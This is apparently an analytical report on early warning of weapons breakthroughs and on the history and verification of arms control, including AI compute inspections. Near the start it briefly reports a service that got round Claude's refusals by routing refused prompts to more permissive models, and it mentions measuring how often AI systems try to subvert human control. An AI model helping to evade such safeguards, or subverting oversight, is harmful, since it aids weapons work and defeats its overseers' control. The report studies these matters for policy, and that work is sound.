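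That search began with a group that was already suspect, and searching all users would produce many more false alarms. If one account in 100,000 belonged to a weapons programme and the indicator were as good as in the example above, only about one in 5,600 flagged accounts would belong to a programme.

Bans can also push users elsewhere. One service that gave biologists covert access to Claude was back within days of a ban, and its developer then used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. A company may sometimes learn more about a weapons programme by letting its users keep their access and monitoring them, but it would then be helping to build the weapon.

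Capability evaluations, tests of what an AI model can do, might give an earlier warning. Anthropic has started to test whether its models can locate people from scraps of information and engineer drones to hit a moving target, and reports steady progress on both. Such tests can show that a weapon has become easier to build, but not that anyone is building it. The National Academies quote Handel's advice on technological surprise, which was to assume that the enemy knows as much as you do. By that rule, a government that finds a dangerous ability in its own country's models should prepare for rivals to have it too.

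Langan Riekhof and Lin think intelligence agencies could themselves use AI to search papers, patents and trade records for new capabilities, and to run simulations in minutes that would take people weeks. This would help most when the evidence is scattered, as it was before Pearl Harbor. It might have helped less in 1947, when the CIA's analysts had already seen that the evidence about calcium did not fit their uranium estimate but trusted the estimate anyway.

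### Proposals for government warning

Several proposals from 2026 would give governments earlier notice of AI-driven breakthroughs. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to track how far they have automated their own research, and governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. The measures they favour include how companies divide their computing power between uses, what share of research spending goes on capital instead of staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert human control. These figures could show that research in general was speeding up, but not that someone was developing a particular weapon.

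Other proposals concern what governments do with the information. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, wants federal agencies to improve their strategic foresight and bring in more people who understand AI. That might have helped with DeepSeek, where officials lacked contact with researchers. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have a federal department prepare for national security crises caused by advanced AI, including by planning how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters.

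Langan Riekhof and Lin also want an official devil's advocate to make decision-makers consider unlikely events. In 1978, Betts listed that remedy among popular reforms that were either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or likely to create new problems while solving old ones. Leaders may find it easy to ignore an official whose job is to disagree, but if they always listened, they would act on many false alarms.

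Planning responses in advance seems more promising, because it does not depend on correct predictions. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that governments write and rehearse plans for specific surprises, such as a quantum computer that can break today's encryption. A plan could start with cheap steps that are worth taking even when the chance that a weapons programme exists is only 15%, such as inspections, extra monitoring or buying medical supplies.

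## How long arms control has taken after a new weapon appeared

A government that knows what its rivals are building still has to agree on a limit with them. Agreement has usually taken at least a decade from the weapon's appearance, and sometimes more than half a century, though the figure depends on which events mark the start and end.

### Where to start and stop counting

A submarine first sank a warship in 1864, during the American Civil War, but submarines did not seriously threaten merchant shipping until the First World War. A treaty regulated their attacks on merchant ships in 1930, 66 years after that first sinking and 16 years after the First World War began. Few governments worry about a weapon that hardly works, so counting from its invention usually makes diplomats look slower than they were.

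The end date is just as uncertain, because it could be when governments sign a treaty, when enough of them have ratified it for it to enter into force, or when they hold back. Most signatories of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests have observed it, although it has never entered into force. The submarine rules did enter into force, but they failed in the next war.

The table below measures the time from a weapon's first large-scale use in war or, where there was none, from its first successful test or launch. It gives two end dates, both dates of signature. Most of the treaty dates come from Scharre and Lamberth's survey of arms control through history.

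| Weapon | Counted from | First substantial limit | Years | Stronger limit | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison gas | Attack at Ypres, 1915 | Ban on use, 1925 | 10 | Ban on possession, 1993 | 78 |
| Submarines | Attacks on merchant ships, 1914 | Rules for such attacks, 1930 | 16 | None | – |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 18 | Cuts in long-range weapons (START), 1991 | 46 |
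| Intercontinental missiles | First Soviet test, 1957 | Freeze on new launchers (SALT I), 1972 | 15 | START, 1991 | 34 |
| Missiles with several warheads | First American tests, 1968 | Cap on their number (SALT II, never ratified), 1979 | 11 | START, 1991 | 23 |
| Military use of space | Sputnik, 1957 | Ban on nuclear tests in space, 1963 | 6 | Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | 10 |
| Anti-personnel mines | Second World War, about 1940 | Rules on use, 1980 | 40 | Ban, 1997 | 57 |
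| Cluster munitions | Second World War, about 1940 | Ban, 2008 | 68 | The same ban | 68 |

The first limits took 23 years on average, close to the 25 years assumed in the earlier backlog example. Half came within about 15 years, but mines and cluster munitions raise the average. For the seven weapons that have a stronger limit, that limit took 45 years on average. These averages are rough, partly because START counts three times.

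Much of this time passed before serious negotiations began. The mine ban is the extreme case. Seventy-five governments met in Ottawa in October 1996 to discuss mines, and 122 signed a ban 14 months later. Campaigners had lobbied for six years before that, and armies had used mines for decades.

### Poison gas, 1899 to 1993

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases. The agreement came 16 years before the first large gas attack but did not prevent it.

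Scharre and Lamberth describe how the agreement broke down. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, to no effect. Germany did not want to miss out on a useful weapon, so it fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915. These had no effect either. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 men.

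France and Britain protested, and Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. That technically exempted the canisters but not the earlier shells. Britain released chlorine from canisters a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells openly. By the end of the war they had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells.

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. The Protocol entered into force in 1928, according to EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Arms Control History*. Many states declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas against them, so in practice they promised only not to use it first.

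In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used gas on the battlefield. Japan used some against China, which had none. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war, helped but was not decisive. The great powers also expected retaliation if they used gas, and they had learned in the previous war that it would not win battles. "No gas" was also a simple rule that enemies could follow without discussing it.

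The 1925 Geneva Protocol allowed states to make and store gas. A ban on possession is harder to check than a ban on use, because stockpiles are easier to hide than attacks. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections, which it had long resisted, and in 1993 governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2022, inspectors had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stocks, but Syria's government had used chemical weapons both before and after joining the convention.

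### Submarines and rules they could not follow

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the 1899 conference. Delegates voted it down, and many of them thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts.

That left submarines under the ordinary law of naval war. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost concealment, its main protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

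German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at the start of the First World War. In November 1914 Britain declared the North Sea a military area and in effect blockaded Germany. Germany responded in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. After American protests, Germany restrained its submarines for periods. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on submarines or ram them, which made it even more dangerous for a submarine to give a warning. In January 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare.

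After the First World War, Britain proposed a ban on submarines, but France and others refused. The treaties of 1930 and 1936 instead repeated the old rules. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow them, and he relaxed the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The 16 years in the table therefore measure the time to an agreement that never worked in wartime. After more than a century, there is still no working limit on submarine warfare.

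### Nuclear weapons, from the Baruch Plan to SALT

The first proposal to control nuclear weapons came in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

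The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. It would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949.

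In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public pressure to end testing grew. Formal talks began in 1958 but stalled over inspections, because underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the negotiators stopped trying to ban underground tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without entering one another's territory. Testing moved underground, and most of the world's nuclear tests took place after the ban.

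Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament, and the other parties agreed not to acquire any. The treaty did not limit the size of the existing arsenals. According to Scharre and Lamberth, many observers had expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades. There are now nine.

Talks on US and Soviet nuclear arsenals go back to a secret letter that President Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. In the letter, which Perkovich quotes in *No Losers*, Johnson warned that if both countries built missile defences, and then more missiles to get through them, they would pay "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in late 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile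 defences, and SALT I froze the construction of launchers for intercontinental missiles.

SALT I did not cover the newest weapon, missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The United States first tested them in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970, while the talks were under way. Because the freeze counted launchers, both countries could add thousands of warheads without breaking it. Only five years passed between Johnson's letter and the signing, but that was long enough for the new missiles to be tested and deployed. If weapons technology advanced ten times as fast, it would change as much in those five years as it once did in fifty.

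### What ended the delays

A shock sometimes led governments to negotiate. The test ban followed the Cuban Missile Crisis by ten months, and the horror of gas in the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol. But the Baruch Plan failed even though Hiroshima was a bigger shock than either. Frightened governments may want an agreement more, but they still have to settle who gives up what, and in which order.

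Limits on nuclear weapons were easier to agree on in 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in the number of long-range missiles. EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning lists acceptance of parity among the foundations of nuclear arms control, along with a world divided into two blocs. Yet rivals have also signed unequal agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. The treaty and its successors limited navies for 14 years, until Japan let the limits lapse. Japan had long resented the unequal ratio, and this probably shortened the agreement's life.

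Better monitoring helped states reach the SALT agreements, because satellites could count missile silos without inspectors. But states signed the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it through Biopreparat. Governments will apparently sign a ban they cannot check, though this makes cheating easier. Restraint in submarine warfare, by contrast, collapsed even though everyone could see the sinkings.

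Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value matters most, and the example of gas supports this view. But the United States and the Soviet Union also gave up weapons they valued. In 1987, after seven years of negotiations, they signed a treaty banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles could strike with so little warning that each side had good reason to fear the other's. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

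These causes are hard to separate with so few cases. For example, parity and satellite monitoring arrived at roughly the same time, so it is impossible to tell from SALT which mattered more.

### Counting successes and failures

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions. Sorting their verdicts gives the following count:

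| Outcome | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Wholly or mostly successful | 25 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived, or later collapsed | 6 |
| Mixed | 4 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 arms control attempts with a known outcome, 61% succeeded, but that rate would be a poor forecast for the next dangerous weapon. Several of the successes kept weapons out of places where armies had little use for them, such as Antarctica, the moon and the seabed. The attempts also overlap, since several of them cover chemical weapons. A limit can also count as a success without solving much of the problem, as the limits on nuclear testing do.

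The kind of limit seems to matter. Three of the listed treaties, the submarine rules and the 1980 protocols on mines and incendiary weapons, regulated how states could use a weapon in war without banning it. Two failed and the third had mixed results. Complete bans did better, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to their clarity. Whether a limit was legally binding made little difference. Germany broke a binding declaration in 1915, while exporters of chemical and biological technology have coordinated their controls through the informal Australia Group since 1985, with general success.

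### How states lose control they had gained

Some of the successes in Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 count have since weakened. In March 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* calls this the first time any state had left a humanitarian arms control treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then announced that they would leave the mine ban because of the security threat from Russia's war in Ukraine. All five had left by 20 February 2026.

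Governments took more than half a century to ban anti-personnel mines, but a country at peace can withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025. Russia, China and the United States had never joined, so the five countries had given up a weapon that Russia, their most likely enemy, kept. Finland had suggested as early as 2014 that it might withdraw.

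New START, the last limit on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had lost much of its value before it expired in February 2026. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two countries made 18 inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sharing data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that American officials still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

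In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits informally for another year. President Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a new and better one. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The limits may therefore have survived tacitly for a time, but without inspections or exchanges of data.

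No replacement has followed. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen. Their declaration promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). It sets no date, and the leaders announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

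Both arsenals could grow faster than diplomats are likely to write a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks and add warheads to its submarines over many months. The federation considers it highly unlikely that both countries would load every missile and bomber to the maximum, but if they did, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. SIPRI, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), expects deployments on both sides to rise in the coming years.

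A single figure for the delay also leaves out how long the limit lasts. Intercontinental missiles came under their first limit 15 years after they appeared, but in 2026 they were again under no binding limit.

### Weapons that never came under control

The table includes only weapons that states eventually agreed to limit. Hiram Maxim built his machine gun in 1884, and machine guns killed huge numbers of soldiers in the First World War, but no treaty bans them. They therefore have no delay to include in an average. Scharre and Lamberth stress that states usually compete without arms control, but their survey covers only attempts at control, so it also leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit.

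Leaving out weapons that states never limited can greatly shorten the median delay. If the table included eight such weapons, the average of the completed delays would still be 23 years, but the median for all 16 weapons would rise from about 15 years to at least 68, because half of them would have no end date.

The table also leaves out cases at the other extreme, such as blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had fielded them, so the delay was zero or less. Some weapons without a treaty don't need one, because they became obsolete or somebody found a good defence.

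Estimating the backlog of uncontrolled weapons requires knowing what share of new weapons never comes under control, which a list of treaties cannot show, and the average delay for the rest.

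## Why arms control agreements are rare

Two rivals that both arm often end up with much the same balance of power as before, but less money. They could agree to avoid the expense but rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. The paper considers the usual explanation, fear that the other side would cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect it.

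### A model of inspections and their risks

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman imagine a state B that could build a new weapon and a state A that fears it. Without a deal, B builds the weapon because stronger forces would get it better terms in disputes with A, and A may respond by building its own weapons or starting a preventive war. Under a deal, A would offer B better terms, B would not build the weapon, and both would avoid the expense of arming or fighting.

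B will keep the deal only if A is likely enough to notice cheating. Sometimes A's satellites and spies can manage that alone. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, who may also discover where its forces are weak. If they learn too much, A would gain more by attacking or outbuilding B than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this and will not let them in. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if

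τ_min ≤ τ_max

Here τ is the chance that A detects secret weapons work in a given period. The lowest chance that would deter B is τ_min, and the highest that B can safely allow is τ_max.

The lower limit comes from comparing what B risks by cheating with what it could gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most A can offer B for complying. λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and k is the cost of that work. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. δ is the discount factor, which is slightly below 1. The left side includes both λ and the chance of detection because B loses its reward if the work produces the weapon or if A detects the work first.

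Suppose S is 20, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is 0.95, and each period is one year. If secret work has a 10% chance of success each year, A needs only an 11% chance of detecting it. If faster research raises the chance of success to 30%, A needs at least a 57% chance. If A has a 20% chance of detecting the work through its own intelligence, the two states can agree without inspections in the slow case. In the fast case they need inspectors, and if B can safely allow only a 40% chance of detection, they cannot agree. These figures are illustrative, but they show how faster weapons research could rule out an otherwise workable agreement.

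In the model, some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, however quickly B could arm. That result assumes that A can watch B almost perfectly and never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms make deals harder to keep, since a state that complies might still be punished.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of rivalries covering almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The first is the conflict over Iraq's weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, only very intrusive inspections could have satisfied the United States, which had missed much of Iraq's earlier programme. But the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The Iraqi security service that hid the weapons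 programmes also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were of such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, so the obstruction that misled American intelligence was apparently meant to protect Saddam.

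Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this conflict between transparency and security, but that is hard to know. Inspections threatened Saddam largely because the United States wanted to remove him, and a government with that aim might not have settled for disarmament.

The interwar powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, and France insisted on inspections. Britain's Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors would find some stocks of war material dangerously low. Ministers also feared that inspections would show France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, how little that promise was worth. The United States did not want inspections to reveal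 its defences in the Philippines to Japan.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows how negotiators can get around the problem. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed inspections at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. One banned Soviet missile looked identical to a permitted one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

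### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies on two dimensions, distinguishability and integration, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies to AI. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, checking compliance takes more intrusive inspections. Integration is how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology. Inspectors of a highly integrated technology see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

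| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely do the economy and the armed forces use it? | Prospects for a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range nuclear missiles | Yes, since about 1970 | For a few tasks | Good |
| Biotechnology | Hardly | Very widely | Poor |
| Drones | Often not | Very widely | Poor |
| Large AI computing clusters | They can see the building but not what it computes | Increasingly widely | Uncertain |

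Difficulty in telling a technology's civilian uses from its military ones need not, alone, prevent an agreement. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but such plants are few and are separate from other military activity. Governments could therefore let international inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants without revealing much about their armed forces.

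Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, notes that AI clusters are easier to find than biological laboratories because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But one cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking what it computes might have to learn how a company trains its best models or how quickly a country can mobilise computing power.

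Limits on a technology can also become easier or harder to check over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads, using the same boosters. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, so American analysts could tell the two apart. Limits on space weapons became harder to check. In 1967, when satellites did only a few jobs, governments could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. If technology developed faster, a limit might be easy to check for only a year or two.

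### The Biological Weapons Convention

Arms control is especially hard in biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspectors checking its use might see trade secrets elsewhere in the factory. The Biological Weapons Convention set up no inspections to tell these uses apart, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

The convention's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley lists disputes over commercial secrets, research on defence against biological weapons, and export controls. The dispute over export controls was an ordinary political quarrel, but the model would predict the other two, because inspectors would have entered drug companies and military laboratories.

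In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to discuss verification and six other topics. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. CBW Events' daily reports from the talks, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), record that in August 2026 the United States questioned references to legally binding measures and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deadlock over trade between members that want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful work and members that want to keep the right to refuse such access.

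By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)), but members can withdraw their consent to any paragraph until they have agreed on the whole text. Almost all the verification paragraphs are settled, but they mostly concern what future discussions should cover, so even complete agreement would not start any inspections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that failure could put the members back at "square one".

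The group's final session opened on 7 December, giving it five working days to finish its work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Members will consider the group's report at a conference in 2027. The group's chair has warned that some measures may have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, unless members find a way to put them into effect immediately.

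The convention also fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's model, which implies that states will not sign a ban they cannot check. One possible explanation is that many governments, though evidently not the Soviet government, thought biological weapons had little military value and so saw little reason to cheat.

### Whether states want a limit

Scharre and Lamberth give military value a larger role. Their first criterion is the desirability of arms control, which depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately or threatens the political order. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but they are so effective that the states that have them will not give them up.

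Their second criterion, feasibility, depends on how clear the limit is, whether armies can follow it in practice, whether states can see that others are following it, and how many states have to take part. The United States and the Soviet Union could manage complicated rules partly because only two governments had to agree. A limit on cheap drones would need the agreement of many more governments.

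Other scholars emphasize politics. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims: to disarm, to make a first strike less tempting, and to gain an advantage over a rival. He argues that successful agreements have served several of these aims at once, and that the 1972 treaty on missile defences served all three. By this account, even a perfect sensor for detecting violations would not help if too few people in each government wanted an agreement.

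How much verification is enough is a political choice. Opponents of a treaty can always describe some way of cheating that inspectors might miss. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, points out that neither number came from seismology.

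Coe and Vaynman reply that these domestic fights are bitter because the trade-off is severe. If intrusive inspections were safe, governments could satisfy their own sceptics by accepting more of them. That seems a weak explanation for 1963, because four extra visits a year would hardly have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, though the two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The 1987 treaty fits both accounts, because the new sensor reduced what inspectors would see and Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

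### AI as an inspector

AI could raise the chance of detection without more intrusive inspections, for example by searching satellite images for unusual construction. In the model, that would help states reach agreements that need no inspectors.

Daley warns that the same ability makes inspections more dangerous. Records of when a cluster's chips were busy might look harmless, but an AI system could combine them with data on power use, hiring and publications to work out when a laboratory would finish its next model. A government must also consider what future systems might infer from records it shares today. It may therefore share less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

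One remedy is to design inspections that reveal only whether a state is complying, as the missile sensor did in 1987. Chips could use cryptography to confirm how much computing a company had done without disclosing what it computed. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would withstand a determined government. Fujimoto and Benz add that missile inspectors could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could check. No comparable test can show in advance what harm an AI system might do.

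Faster technical change would also make some definitions obsolete. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any AI training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. As training methods improve, companies could build equally dangerous models below the threshold. They could also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers questions.

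Negotiators can keep a treaty's definitions from becoming outdated as technology changes by defining a weapon by its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it already covers viruses that nobody has yet designed. But inspectors can count missiles or measure computing power far more easily than they can judge purpose, so such definitions tend to require more intrusive inspections.

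Governments could revise technical limits regularly, but they would need a way to check compliance with each new one. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI agreements could not wait that long and wants governments, companies and independent scientists to start testing verification methods together before negotiating positions harden. They would work in short cycles so that they could revise the trials as the technology changes.

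## Banning weapons before they are fielded

Preventive arms control faces the Collingridge dilemma. A weapon is easiest to give up before armed forces depend on it, but at that stage nobody has seen what it does in battle.

### Judging a weapon in advance

In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, the physicist Altmann (2026) describes a four-step method. Scientists first work out what the technology could physically do, such as how a weapon's effect would travel and what it would do to a target. Second, they ask how armed forces would probably use it, including in unusual ways. Third, they judge the results against a set of criteria. Fourth, if the technology does badly on even one criterion, they design possible limits and ways to verify them, and consider how far the limits must cover civilian uses. Ideally, governments would then negotiate limits.

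*Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (Altmann, 2005) lists ten criteria in three groups and applies them to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices on a scale of millionths of a millimetre.

| Group | What the criteria ask | A worry about nanotechnology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaties and law | Would the technology undermine arms control, break the laws of war or help make weapons of mass destruction? | Tiny armed robots could do the work of land mines without meeting the legal definition of a mine |
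| Stability | Would it make a surprise attack more tempting, start an arms race or spread easily? | Small satellites could ram the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack |
| People, environment and society | Would it cause harm even in peacetime? | Firearms without metal could help terrorists |

Preventive bans rely on forecasts, which are often wrong. In 2006, Altmann estimated when particular military uses of nanotechnology would arrive. About a third of the estimates proved roughly right, while the remaining uses needed another five to ten years. A ban that comes too early may do little harm, but governments may stop listening if they are repeatedly warned about weapons that don't arrive.

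Altmann argued in 2005 that limits among advanced countries would also keep such weapons away from terrorists, even though terrorists would not sign a treaty. They were unlikely to develop the weapons themselves, he reasoned, and would more probably get them from states. That argument becomes weaker if AI lets small groups do research that once needed a government.

Altmann names ten treaties with preventive elements, but concedes that they did not significantly slow the general race for better weapons.

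### Explosive bullets, 1868

The first attempt to ban a weapon before it was widely used concerned bullets that exploded on impact. Their designers meant them to be fired at ammunition wagons, and the early ones exploded only against hard surfaces. By 1867, newer versions also exploded inside people, who died in agony.

Russia offered to renounce explosive bullets if other countries did, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. It may also have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting them. Nineteen states signed a declaration against explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, points out that heavier shells were no less lethal, and that the ban mattered less than the declaration's preamble, which set out the principle that weapons should not aggravate the suffering of soldiers already out of action.

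The parties promised restraint only "in case of war among themselves", according to the text quoted by Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies. Britain had asked for this clause, which left it free to use explosive bullets in colonial wars because almost all the signatories were European.

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive bullets, but its wording soon failed to cover new designs. In the late 1890s Britain began making bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded in the body instead of exploding. When members of Parliament objected in 1898, the government answered that the declaration covered only explosive bullets, but it struggled to explain how the new ones fitted the declaration's spirit. At the Hague conference of 1899, other governments used the similarity between the two kinds of bullet to argue for a ban on expanding ones, partly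 because they expected it to hurt only Britain. Britain accepted that ban in 1907 to protect its reputation.

The original declaration did not cover the next type of bullet, but it gave Britain's critics an argument they would not otherwise have had. The United States still reviews new military bullets for unnecessary suffering.

### Bombing from balloons, 1899

The delegates at The Hague also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Balloons drifted with the wind, so bombs dropped from them could not be aimed accurately. The delegates expected steerable airships to be more accurate and did not want to give them up.

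The ban had run out by the time of the second Hague conference in 1907, and too few states ratified a renewal. France, Germany and Italy, which had made progress in aviation, opposed renewing it. Britain had refused to ratify the ban in 1899 but now wanted to extend it, because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The conference did amend the rules of land warfare so that the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns covered attack "by whatever means".

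An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aircraft in November 1911, in what is now Libya. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Lawyers drafted rules in 1923 against bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted them. At the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but critics objected that airliners could be converted into bombers.

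States agreed on detailed rules for attacks from the air only in 1977, 78 years after the balloon ban. Before then, the League of Nations cited the unratified 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities, and a Tokyo court treated those rules as customary law in 1963. The early rules had some influence, but they did not protect the cities bombed in the Second World War.

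### Nuclear weapons in orbit and missile defences

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It does not ban conventional weapons there. In the almost 60 years since, no state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. But soon after the treaty was agreed, the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. The American government decided that this did not break the treaty. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied.

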